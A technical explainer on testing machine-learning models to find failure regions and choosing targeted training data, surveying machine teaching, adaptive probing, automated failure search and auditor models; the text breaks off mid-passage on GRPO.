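# Finding a model's weaknesses and choosing training data to fix them

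## Testing a learner before training it further

A trained machine-learning model usually does better on some kinds of input than on others. Its developer can test it to find out where it does badly, then use the results to decide what to train it on next. Researchers have tried this with language models, image models and systems that act over many steps, such as a program that steers through a maze. The simpler alternative is to train the model on more examples of everything.

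*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke down results on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, for GPT-4o mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in July 2024. The model solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. An average over the whole collection doesn't show that 26-point gap. These results are now dated. By August 2026 the strongest models were close to a perfect score on the benchmark, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no score on MATH-500, its widely used 500-problem sample.

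Suppose the developer of such a model can add 1,000 training examples, the budget that *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set for each method it compared. The developer could choose general mathematics problems or mostly trigonometric geometry. If trigonometric geometry makes up 2% of the general supply (an invented figure), a general batch will contain about 20 examples of it, while a batch devoted entirely to it will contain 1,000. But if the topic also makes up 2% of the test questions, raising the model's accuracy on it from 49% to 75% will raise the overall score by only about half a point, unless the practice also helps with other problems.

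Training of this kind is usually *fine-tuning*, which means training a working model further on a comparatively small set of new examples. Each example pairs an input with a good output, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its own output closer to the good one. The model uses the same numbers for every task, so training on geometry can improve or worsen its algebra.

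To find out whether the training worked, the developer needs a *held-out test set*, a set of questions that nobody has used for training or for deciding what to train on. Without one, a high score may only show that the model has seen the questions before. Keeping test questions out of the training data can be hard. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, examined a standard test set of 76 photographs of camouflaged animals and found that 50 were copies of images in the usual training data. The copies were in different file formats from the originals, so the standard check for duplicates found none of them.

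### Terms

The *learner* is the model that the developer tests and then trains further. Papers usually call the learner the student when there is also a teacher. A *probe* is one input that the developer gives the learner to see how it responds, such as a mathematics problem. For a program in a maze, a probe is a starting position, and the response is the direction the program moves.

*Diagnosis* uses the learner's responses to describe where it is weak, usually by naming one or more *failure regions*. A failure region is a describable group of inputs on which the learner does markedly worse than elsewhere, such as "problems that need trigonometry to analyse a figure". A list of the problems the learner got wrong isn't enough to describe a failure region, because nobody could tell from it whether a new problem belongs on the list. Zeng and colleagues call the questions used for diagnosis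 the *profiling set*, and they keep it separate from the test set they later use to judge the result.

*Targeted data* are training examples that someone selects, writes or generates because of a diagnosis. *Passive collection* is gathering examples without regard to what the learner gets wrong, for instance by drawing them at random. A *repair* is an attempt to remove a weakness by further training on targeted data.

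A *random control* is a second copy of the learner, trained the same way on the same amount of data, but with that data drawn at random. Almost any extra practice in a subject may help, so if a learner improves after 1,000 geometry problems, the developer needs the control to find out whether 1,000 randomly drawn problems would have worked as well.

### The cycle

The whole procedure has six steps, and each one produces something that the next one needs.

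1. Test. The developer runs the learner on a set of probes and records every result separately. The next step needs this item-by-item record; an average would be useless to it.
2. Group. The developer sorts the probes into kinds and works out the learner's score on each. This yields a short list of possible failure regions, each with a score and the number of probes behind it.
3. Explain. For each region on the list, the developer looks for the reason the learner fails there. The result is a suspected cause, and a judgement about whether more examples could remove it.
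4. Choose data. The developer finds, writes or generates examples that address the suspected cause, up to the limit of the budget. A careful developer also draws a random set of the same size.
5. Train. One copy of the learner trains on the targeted data and another on the random set, with identical settings, so two models go forward to the retest.
6. Retest. The developer compares both models with the original on held-out questions, some from inside the failure region and some from outside. The comparison shows whether the weakness shrank, whether targeting deserves the credit, and whether the learner got worse at anything else. Whatever it still fails can start another round.

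Developers often skip the step of finding out why a model fails. Gupta and colleagues complain that most evaluations report where a model fails but not why. A low mathematics score may come from choosing the wrong equation or from slips in arithmetic, and examples that fix one problem may not help with the other. The cause also determines what kind of data to get. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), which concerns a model that works with charts, uses training rules that check how often a weak item has already appeared in training. More examples are the obvious remedy if the item has rarely appeared, but if the model still fails after seeing it often, the item may simply be hard.

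Sometimes more data is the wrong remedy. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a pilot training run in which the team noticed the model giving repetitive replies to greetings and common questions. AI agents traced the replies back through six data pipelines, with more than 30 processing stages in total, to particular sources of faulty material. Extra examples of good greetings would have left the fault in place. The team instead changed the processing at those stages and evaluated the model again.

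### Who chooses the examples

Passive collection of training data takes no account of the learner. In *active learning*, the learning algorithm picks the inputs on which its predictions are least certain from a large unlabelled pool, and a person supplies the right answers. In diagnosis, a developer or another program acting as teacher chooses the data after testing the learner against known right answers.

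*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018), by Zhu, Singla and colleagues, uses a toy problem to show how much the choice of training examples can matter. A learner must find a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Every input below the cut-off is labelled "negative" and every input above it "positive".

With *n* random examples, the average gap between neighbouring points is 1/*n*. The examples show only that the cut-off lies between the highest negative and the lowest positive, so finding it to within a thousandth takes about 1,000 of them. An active learner queries the label of the midpoint, discards the half of the line that cannot contain the cut-off, and repeats. Each query halves the uncertainty, so about 10 are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs only 2 examples, one just below it and one just above, even if the required precision is a millionth.

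Real developers should not expect savings like the teacher's, because the teacher knows both the exact answer and how the student will learn from each example. Zhu and colleagues show that the second kind of knowledge is essential. If the student's algorithm pulls its estimates towards zero by an unknown amount, no finite set of examples is certain to teach it the exact target. They suggest that the teacher "probe" the student by asking for a prediction on a new input and using the reply to work out what kind of student it is. Such diagnosis makes up for what the teacher does not know about the learner, and the developer of a large language model knows far less about the model than the teacher in the toy problem knows about the student.

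Active learning has a longer record on real tasks. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a program that learns to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 0.810 when it chose which posts to have labeled and 0.730 when the posts were chosen at random. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, picks inputs near the boundary where the learner switches from one answer to the other, and assumes that the learner already handles the rest correctly. This assumption fails where the learner is confidently wrong, and the rule passes over those inputs.

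Diagnosis can catch a confident error if someone has placed a probe where the error occurs and has the right answer for comparison. Every probe therefore needs an answer in advance, whereas active learning can start from unlabelled inputs and request labels only for the ones it selects. The two approaches can overlap. Dobhal and Singh, for example, used the learner's uncertainty to find its weak regions and then generated new training images for those regions.

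The idea of testing first comes from the classroom. Wang, Wu and Goodman (2022), in *Know Thy Student*, whose teacher is a small statistical program, took it from concept tests, the short quizzes that some teachers give at the start of a class to see what the students have already understood. (The teaching technique called "active learning" is a different thing from the machine-learning method.)

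Schools also offer some evidence on whether such testing helps. Lichtenberger, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced conceptual understanding through formative assessment*, randomly assigned 29 Swiss physics teachers to three ways of teaching the same 14 lessons, and analysed the results of 604 students. One group of teachers received the results of a diagnostic test and built a lesson around the gaps it showed. Their students averaged 30.5 points out of 49 on a final test of understanding. Students who answered the same diagnostic questions, but whose teachers didn't receive the results, averaged 27.0, and students in ordinary lessons averaged 24.4. The difference between these last two groups was not statistically significant after adjustment for prior knowledge and other differences, so the study did not detect a clear benefit from testing alone. The first group also had specially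 trained teachers and discussions between classmates, so its higher scores can't be attributed entirely to the diagnosis.

### Does diagnosis pay, and what if it is wrong?

Diagnosing a model's weaknesses costs money that could buy more training data. To decide how to allocate 1,000 training examples for a finance model, Gupta and colleagues graded its answers to 629 prompts against 10,806 criteria. They took the criteria from an existing collection, but a developer in a new field might have to pay experts to write them. The researchers compared the targeted data with a random control, using the same number of training examples for each, but did not include the diagnosis in the cost of targeting.

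Even on those terms the results vary. Llama-3.1-8B, one of their four models, averaged 42.5 on finance after training on targeted data and 36.6 for the random control. Qwen3-8B, another of the four, averaged 61.5 and 61.2 on legal, a difference too small to justify targeting. Dobhal and Singh, in a study of 103 training runs, found no benefit from targeting. They also point out that targeted data differ from random data both in which groups they favor and in how unevenly they are spread across the groups, and either could produce an effect. Separating the two requires a *same-shape control*, a learner that trains on data just as unevenly spread, but with the groups assigned without regard to weakness.

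Chance alone will produce some false failure regions. If a learner is right 75% of the time on everything and its answers are sorted into 100 groups of 20, on average one or two groups will score 50% or less. A developer who trusts those scores will spend the budget on weaknesses that do not exist.

A flawed test can do more harm than an unlucky result. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a group of requests about ethical and inclusive communication in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A developer who took the low rank for a weakness and tried to fix it would have trained the model to comply with toxic requests.

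Retesting will catch some of these mistakes, but a disappointing result is hard to interpret because problems that need different corrections can produce the same score. *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design training data, lists several possible reasons for a failed round. The diagnosis may have been wrong, the new examples may not have shown the behaviour they were meant to teach, invalid examples may have passed the filter, or the training format may not have matched the test format.

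## A small complete case: a teacher that questions its student first

Nobody can predict exactly how one more training example will change a large language model. In a study presented at a 2022 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wang and colleagues used small programs as both teacher and students. The students are simple enough that a reader can work out much of an example's effect on paper. The teacher asks a student a few questions, estimates what it needs, and then builds its training data.

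### Machine teaching

*Machine teaching* is the problem of building the smallest training set that leads a given learning algorithm to a chosen result. As in the cut-off problem, the teacher knows the right answer and how the student learns. The answer is usually the finished model's *parameters*, a list of numbers, and the teacher works backwards from them to the examples.

A teacher that has the right parameters could normally copy them into the student, but sometimes this is impossible. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can classify rocks but cannot put that skill directly into a student's head, and so has to pick good samples to show. Their other example is an attacker who cannot edit a spam filter but can send it emails, which it keeps learning from.

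The *teaching dimension* is the size of the smallest sufficient training set. It was 2 in the cut-off problem, but *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) gives a case where it is 1. If the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and all of them lie below the cut-off, the single example "10 is negative" is enough.

Theorists have to rule out codes that teacher and student agree on beforehand. If both knew that showing item 7 meant "rule number 7", one example could teach any rule. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) proves that, in the finite case, teaching without such codes never needs more examples than the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is and also governs how many random examples a learner needs.

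### One example, and one wrong guess

Wang and colleagues' first student uses *ridge regression*. It predicts a number by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results, written x·w. To learn, it looks for the weights w that make this quantity smallest, summed over its examples:

½(y − x·w)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error on an example with input x and label y. The second, which the student counts only once, is a penalty on large weights, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. (Wang and colleagues print the error term without the ½, but their teaching example is only correct with it, as in Liu and Zhu's original.)

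Let w∗ be the weights that the teacher wants the student to learn. One example is enough:

x = a·w∗, y = (λ + ‖x‖²)/a

where a is any number except zero. To see why, suppose the student has only this example. Any part of w that doesn't point along x leaves the prediction unchanged and adds to the penalty, so the student's answer must be a multiple of x, say w = s·x. Putting that into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = y/(λ + ‖x‖²). The student therefore learns

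w = y·x/(λ + ‖x‖²)

and with the teacher's x and y this is exactly w∗. The teaching dimension is 1, however many weights there are.

Suppose a student has λ = 50 and a single weight whose correct value is 1. For the input x = 1, the true label is 1, but a student trained on that label would learn a weight of only 1/51, because the penalty pulls the weight towards zero. The teacher has to label the example 51 for the student to learn a weight of 1.

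All this depends on λ. If the teacher assumes a value λ̂ and the true value is λ, the student learns w∗ multiplied by

(λ̂ + ‖x‖²)/(λ + ‖x‖²)

With ‖x‖² = 1, a true λ of 50 and a guess of 1, the resulting weight is 2/51 of the right one, or about 4%. The opposite mistake is worse. If the teacher guesses 50 when the true λ is 1, the weight is 25.5 times the right one, and the error grows without limit as the guess increases.

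A teacher that can choose any input can get around this by choosing a very large one. At ‖x‖² = 10,000, guessing that λ is 1 when it is 50 still gives 10,001/10,050, or 99.5% of the right answer. Real inputs can rarely be that large, since a pixel, for instance, has a maximum brightness. So the teacher has a reason to find out λ first.

### How the teacher asks

The teacher can't observe λ directly, but it can guess values and test how well each one predicts the student's behaviour. Each test uses one probe, and Wang and colleagues allow five. The teacher therefore has to estimate how well all the untried values would do from only a few results. It does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating a whole curve from a few points on it.

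*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) explains how Bayesian optimization works. Before any measurement, the method assumes that inputs close together have similar values. After each measurement, it gives every untested input a best estimate and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and the standard deviation at 1 everywhere, and the first measurement is 2. For a nearby input whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, the estimate rises to 1.8 and the standard deviation falls to 0.44. For a distant input with a correlation of 0.1, the estimate rises to only 0.2 and the standard deviation stays close to 1.

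The next question is where to measure. *Expected improvement* scores each untested input by how much it is likely to beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero improvement. If Δ is the estimate minus the best result so far, and σ is the standard deviation, the score is

Δ·Φ(Δ/σ) + σ·φ(Δ/σ)

where φ is the bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. Compare an input that looks 0.1 worse than the best, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one that looks 0.5 worse, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their scores are about 0.008 and 0.042. The method picks the second, because its wide uncertainty leaves more room for a large gain.

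For ridge regression the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. The teacher starts with a *prior*, a statement of which values of λ are plausible before it has asked anything.
2. It picks the guess λ̂ with the highest expected improvement.
3. It builds the one example that would be right for λ̂, and the student trains on it.
4. It gives the student a test input and asks for a prediction. It also computes what a student with λ̂ would have predicted, and records the squared difference.
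5. It updates the Gaussian process with that difference and goes back to step 2, until it has used its five probes.
6. It takes its best estimate of λ and builds the final teaching example from it.

The student above has a λ of 50. Given a test input of 1, it predicts 1 if the teacher guesses λ correctly. If the teacher guesses 1, the student predicts 0.04, and the squared difference between the two predictions is 0.92. The squared difference falls to 0.15 for a guess of 30, reaches its minimum of zero at 50, and rises to 0.35 for a guess of 80. "Improvement" here means a smaller squared difference.

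The teacher does not need a Gaussian process in this example. It has the student's formula, so it could solve for λ directly from the first answer, 2/51. But a Gaussian process requires only a score for each probe, so the same procedure can be used on a student whose workings nobody can write down.

### Two students with an unknown setting

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training a student:

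- passive learning, with no teacher;
- random teaching, where the teacher guesses at random what the student needs and never asks;
- diagnosis with five randomly chosen probes, followed by teaching;
- diagnosis with five probes chosen by expected improvement, followed by teaching.

In the ridge regression experiment, random teaching became arbitrarily bad as the range of possible λ widened, as expected from the multiplication factor above. Five chosen probes were enough to bring the student's error close to zero. When the student's λ was 1, passive learning on a fixed set of 100 examples did about as well as teaching. At λ = 50, the passive student failed to recover the right weights, but the taught student succeeded.

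I would not read that last result as evidence that well-chosen examples beat random ones.

The passive student received correct labels, while the teacher could write 51 where the truth was 1. Zhu and colleagues call this a "lying" teacher, as opposed to an honest one that must use correct labels. For a single weight and inputs whose squares average 1, a student with λ = 50 reaches 100/150, or two-thirds, of the right weight after 100 correctly labelled examples. The exaggerated label makes up the rest. A developer who controls the training could lower λ instead.

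The second student was a *support vector machine*, which sorts inputs into two classes by drawing a boundary between them, as far as possible from the nearest examples. It too has a penalty λ. Teaching it the exact weights w∗ takes λ‖w∗‖² identical examples, rounded up, so a student with λ = 50 and ‖w∗‖² = 1 needs 50 copies of one example. The teacher queried the student for a test point's distance from the boundary, because class labels alone gave too little information.

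Diagnosis made no difference here, as passive learning, random teaching and diagnosis with chosen probes all produced students that separated the classes. Liu and Zhu's analysis helps to explain why. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, and a single example can teach a boundary through the origin. A wrong guess about λ mostly changes the size of the weights, which doesn't affect the test score. Wang and colleagues also tried overlapping classes, but called the results inconclusive because they had to set the amount of overlap by hand.

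### Finding the way across a grid

The third student moves through a small grid of squares towards a goal, losing a point for every step before it arrives. Some grids are one empty room and others have four rooms. The student keeps a table of the estimated value of each move from each position, and takes the move with the highest value. It may start with no experience or already know one, a few or all of the best routes. The teacher now has to find out where in the grid the student doesn't know the way, which is much closer to looking for a failure region than estimating λ was.

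The teacher compares the student's move at each probed position with its own. (Wang and colleagues' formula gives a 1 for agreement, but their teacher teaches from the highest-scoring positions, so the score must count disagreement.) After five probes, the teacher picks the positions where the Gaussian process predicts the highest scores and demonstrates the full route from each to the goal.

A single move is a rough test because an untrained student can pick the right one by luck. An empty room also often has several equally short routes, so a student that disagrees with the teacher isn't necessarily wrong. Still, the teacher can test positions the student has never reached, whereas DAgger, a well-known method for correcting systems that take actions, queries the teacher only about positions the student visits.

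Teachers that used either kind of diagnosis produced better students than random teaching did, and their demonstrations repeated less of what the student had already seen. Random teaching was the control, since it also supplied correct demonstrations but chose their starting positions at random. This comparison is the study's best evidence that questioning the student first helps.

The headline figure is much larger. Wang and colleagues report that diagnosis followed by teaching needed 2 to 16,000 times fewer training steps than learning by trial and error. But the taught student watched demonstrations, so most of the saving may come from having a guide at all. The figure also leaves out the teacher's own training, which took up to 500,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, until it had the optimal *policy*, meaning the best move from every position. A developer with such a teacher could often use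 it directly instead of training a student.

Random probes did as well as the chosen ones, and tended to do better. Wang and colleagues suspect the score is the problem, since whether one move matches is weak evidence of how badly a student will do. They suggest measuring how much less reward the student would get than the teacher, though that requires knowing the best achievable reward from each position.

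Expected improvement may also be the wrong rule for this task. It is designed to find the single highest point on a curve, which suits the search for one value of λ, but a teacher in a maze needs to find all the places where the student fails. With a yes-or-no score, no later probe can beat the first failure found, so there is no further improvement to find. Frazier describes alternatives that account for how a measurement changes the estimates everywhere, but these are also designed to find a maximum.

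Random probing is also hard to beat when failures are common. If a student fails on half the squares, five random probes have a 97% chance of hitting at least one of them. If it fails on 2% of the squares, the chance is about 10%, and choosing probes well would help far more.

### Asking again as the student learns

Wang and colleagues' teacher asks all its questions before it starts teaching. Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, tested whether it is better to keep asking questions during teaching. They had 62 engineering students guess the average rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an unnamed American city. In each round, a student guessed and then saw one example rent.

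For one group, the program chose every example in response to the student's latest guess. For another, it used the first three guesses to estimate the student's initial beliefs and ignored the rest. A third group saw random rents. The first group's errors were significantly smaller than the other groups' after both 8 and 30 rounds. The second group ended up closer to the random group than to the first. The short diagnosis at the start helped little because the program's model of how people learn was wrong, and it didn't use later guesses to correct its estimate of what the student believed.

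*Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) applies repeated questioning to a simulated driver. The driver is the student, and it learns by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means it watches demonstrations and works out what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. It has to learn, for example, that hitting a pedestrian is ten times as bad as hitting a stone. The simulation has 40 short roads of eight types, with different mixtures of cars, stones, grass and pedestrians.

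The teacher has the best driving policy, but it can't see the student's policy or how the student learns from a demonstration. In each round, it picks the road on which its current estimate of the student could be most wrong and watches the student drive down it once. It uses that drive to infer the student's current priorities, then chooses a demonstration.

For that last step it uses a rule from *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that the teacher can see the student's policy directly. The rule favours demonstrations that the teacher is likely to produce and the student is not. If the teacher would make each of two moves with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.1, the demonstration scores 9 × 9 = 81. If the student is already as likely as the teacher to make each move, it scores 1.

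Zayanov and colleagues defined the student's loss as the gap between its reward and that of the best driving. They counted the rounds each teacher needed to bring this loss below each of three levels, and averaged the counts over 16 runs.

| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations, no questions | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Questions on random roads | 13 | 25 | 49 |
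| Questions on chosen roads | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Questions on chosen roads, old answers count fully | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Sees the student's policy directly | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Here, unlike in the maze, chosen probes beat random ones. The advantage was clearest early on, when chosen probes took 8 rounds and random ones took 13. At the strictest level, chosen probes took 46 rounds and random ones 49, compared with 96 without probes, so most of the long-run gain came from using probes at all. Each probe also revealed more than in the maze because it showed a whole drive, and the teacher chose probes by looking for large possible errors in its estimate instead of a single highest score.

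The teacher that gave old answers full weight did worse than the one that asked no questions. It used standard methods that assume the driver's behaviour stays the same, but this student changed after every demonstration. It did well for the first six rounds, then fell behind as outdated answers piled up. The successful version gives older answers less weight when it chooses a road, so an answer from three rounds earlier counts about 6% as much as the latest. It also worked when the student's learning method differed from the one it assumed.

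These teachers treat every demonstration as taking equal effort. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for longer demonstrations. Its teacher watches a student in a simple grid, infers the student's goal and how far it can see, and picks the demonstration with the highest expected reward after subtracting the penalty. Its students did better than those of teachers that ignored differences between students, and the advantage grew when the teacher's inferences about the student were more accurate.

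Asking more questions doesn't always make an assessment more accurate. On roads without pedestrians, a driver who would avoid them behaves exactly like one who would not. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) formalizes the same problem in teaching, where even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several goals possible. Its method therefore selects environments as well as the feedback to give in them. On environments held out from teaching, its students lost less reward than students taught uniformly on the same budget.

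## Choosing the tests

The teacher in the maze could have tested every square, but nobody can test a language model on every possible request. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on such models, gives an example with eight features of a request, such as its content, its style of persuasion and its share of misspelled words. Even with five settings for each feature, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and many ways to word each one. The developer can try only a tiny fraction of what users might type, and the diagnosis can find weaknesses only in that fraction.

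### Benchmarks and real use

The cheapest source of tests is an existing benchmark. It already has questions and answers, so the developer pays only to run and score the learner, and can compare the result with other models' scores. But a benchmark covers only what its makers thought to include. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) found in *AutoBencher* that Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 among the models they tested on standard economics questions, but ranked 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. A benchmark is also of little use once the learner answers nearly every question correctly, as has happened with MATH.

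A benchmark may also reveal only a few kinds of failure. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared about 240 failures of Llama-3.1-8B on standard benchmarks with about 240 from an automatic search. Grouping the failures by similarity gave 4 clusters for the benchmarks and 19 for the search.

A random sample of real requests shows how often the learner fails in use, which no other source does. The main expense is writing or checking the answers, because real requests arrive without them. Users' votes are a poor substitute, as the toxic requests in Chatbot Arena showed. As in the maze, random probes also tend to miss rare failures. If a kind of request makes up 1 in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none.

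### Searching near known failures

Failures are often close to other failures, so a search can use the ones it has already found to choose the next tests. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, which does this for language tasks by having a language model write tests and a person judge them. A test is an input plus an expectation about the output. For a program that labels sentences positive, negative or neutral, one test is "I am a racial minority", with the expectation that the label is not "negative".

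1. The person picks a topic and supplies a few tests, all of which the learner may pass.
2. The tool puts about seven tests from the topic into a prompt for GPT-3, with the ones closest to failure near the end, where they affect the output most.
3. GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 similar tests. The tool runs them on the learner and sorts them by how badly it did.
4. The person reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and may group them into subtopics.
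5. The tests that the person kept go into the next prompt.

The fourth step matters because GPT-3 often generated tests with the wrong expected result, for example that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative.

One user's session with Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier shows how the search moves toward failures. The classifier assigned "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. Over the next suggestions, that probability rose to 0.28 for a negative sentence about pizza, 0.6 for one about escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The same classifier had a 0% failure rate on negated praise in an earlier test suite written from templates.

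Ten specialists found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, the template tool. Another 24 people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as they did by writing their own examples. This second group always used AdaTest after the manual method, and Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for up to a 2.5-fold improvement.

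They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, on what the search had found, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy on a harder outside test rose from 44.4% to 53.8%, whereas training on template examples lowered it to 32.9%. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 91.9% to 91.1%. The repair took about three rounds of testing and training for each topic, because early rounds often created new faults. For example, after a sentiment model learned not to label neutral sentences about immigration as negative, it began to label openly critical ones as neutral, and only another search exposed this.

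AdaVision does the same for image models, but it retrieves pictures instead of writing sentences. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), the user types a description such as "stop sign", and AdaVision fetches matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images with captions. It finds them with CLIP, a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to that of a fitting description. The user marks each picture as a pass, a failure or off-topic. The next query is a point between the description's embedding and a blend of the embeddings of up to three marked pictures, preferably failures. Users found, for instance, that Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. When a topic is exhausted, GPT-3 suggests others.

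To check that the topics described real weaknesses, Gao and colleagues gathered new pictures for each one. ViT-H/14, a strong image classifier of the time, failed on 28.5% of these pictures, compared with 1.3% of plain photographs of the same objects. Failure rates were 7% to 9% on topics from Domino, a program that clusters the errors in an existing test set.

Fine-tuning on 600 pictures from 30 AdaVision topics raised accuracy on unseen pictures of those topics from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss on the original benchmark. Fine-tuning on 600 plain pictures of the same objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the 18.6-point gain was possible without diagnosing the model's weaknesses.

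These results are from 2022, and searches find fewer failures in stronger models. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. Their adaptive search found failures on 15.3% of its questions to GPT-4.1-mini and 5.2% of its questions to GPT-5.2-chat. In a separate comparison with 200 questions per transcript, adaptive questions exposed failures 7.1% of the time, or about 14 per transcript, and random questions 2.9% of the time, or about 6. Developers of systems that take actions run similar searches in simulators, where they vary the situation instead of the question.

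### Exploiting a failure or covering new ground

A search that always follows its last success can turn up hundreds of variants of one failure and nothing else. To avoid rewarding this, Huang and colleagues suggest scoring a search by counting the failures of each kind only up to a cap, then adding the counts. With a cap of 10, a search that finds 100 failures of one kind scores 10, while one that finds 10 failures of each of ten kinds scores 100.

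Nobody knows the kinds in advance, so the search needs a rule of thumb for where to look next. Khairy and colleagues give each topic the score

failure rate so far + c·√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of probes in total, n is the number on this topic, and c sets how much the search values the unknown. Like expected improvement, this score, an *upper confidence bound*, favours options that the search knows little about, here the topics with few probes.

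Suppose c = 1 and the learner has failed 9 of 45 questions about the order of events and none of 5 about who said what. The scores are 0.49 and 0.88, so the next question is about who said what. If the learner keeps getting these right, the search goes back to the order of events after 12 more questions.

Huang and colleagues use nearly the same rule, and also use it to choose between two ways of writing the next question. One asks a language model for a topic unlike those already covered, and the other changes details in a question near a known failure. The share of effort that went to new topics ranged from 27% to 82% across models and benchmarks, and they found no fixed split that produced the most failures. Each test cost less than $0.10. When they fine-tuned models on the failures, the gains grew up to 150–200 examples and then faded. They suspect the additional failures were too similar.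 If so, searching more widely would have helped more than searching for longer.

AutoBencher searches over topics instead of single questions. A language model proposes five topics, writes 50 questions on each and records the learner's accuracy. Its next prompt includes all the topics and accuracies so far and a request for topics that the learner will find hard. Eight rounds cost about $15. The most accurate model tested got 10% of the standard history questions wrong, compared with 26% of the generated ones when the prompt left out past accuracies and 44% when it included them.

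Searching only for low accuracy could turn up trivia. Li and colleagues therefore kept only the knowledge topics whose Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views. That rule would be wrong for a model that answers questions about rare diseases, for example.

### Working through a prompt space layer by layer

If the developer can list the parts that make up inputs, a program can go through their combinations in order. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, did this for text-to-image models, which draw a picture from a written prompt. They listed 758 things and 437 attributes. The first layer of their search uses prompts that name only a thing, such as a dog. The second layer adds one attribute (a jumping dog), and the third adds another. After a language model removed implausible pairings, about 7.36 million prompts remained.

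The search is *breadth-first*, meaning it finishes one layer before starting the next. For each prompt, the text-to-image model draws 25 pictures, and a second model answers multiple-choice questions about what each picture shows. A prompt counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt.

The program then skips every longer version of a failed prompt. If the model cannot draw "a dog", for example, the program does not test "a jumping dog". For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, this pruning cut the third layer to 4.2% of its full size. It also keeps each failure on the list short and free of unnecessary details, which helps a developer decide what to collect. The pruning assumes that extra attributes only make a prompt harder. Chen and colleagues admit exceptions, since "a red strawberry" may be easier for a model than "a strawberry", but consider them rare.

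The prompts within a layer can run in any order, so a small predictor puts the most likely failures first. It retrains on the results so far after every 10,000 prompts. In the third layer, the search found 10,000 failures in about 12,500 prompts, roughly twice as fast as without the predictor.

| Prompt | Tested | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 758 | 162 | 21% |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 | 84% |
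| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 | 44% |

The share probably drops in the last row because only prompts whose shorter versions had passed got that far. The run needed about 11 million pictures. The model that checked them agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes, so some of the 247,430 failures are probably its mistakes. Each prompt names a single object, so the search did not test whether the model being tested can position objects relative to each other, such as a dog to the left of a cat.

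### Training a second model to find failures

All of these methods search again for every new batch of failures. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, instead trained a model, which they call the auditor, to need only one attempt to write a test that the learner fails. In their system, AuditDM, the learners are models that answer questions about pictures.

The auditor starts out as Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that handles text and images. A training step runs as follows.

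1. The auditor receives a picture. It writes a question about it, a caption for an altered version, or an instruction for editing it.
2. An image generator draws the captioned picture, or an editing model carries out the instruction.
3. The learner answers the question about the original or new picture. So does a group of reference models, drawn from the PaliGemma2, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL families but excluding the learner.
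4. A judge compares the learner's answer with the one the reference models agree on. The reward is 1 if the two differ in meaning and 0 if they do not.
5. A training algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely in future. Only the auditor changes.

The algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

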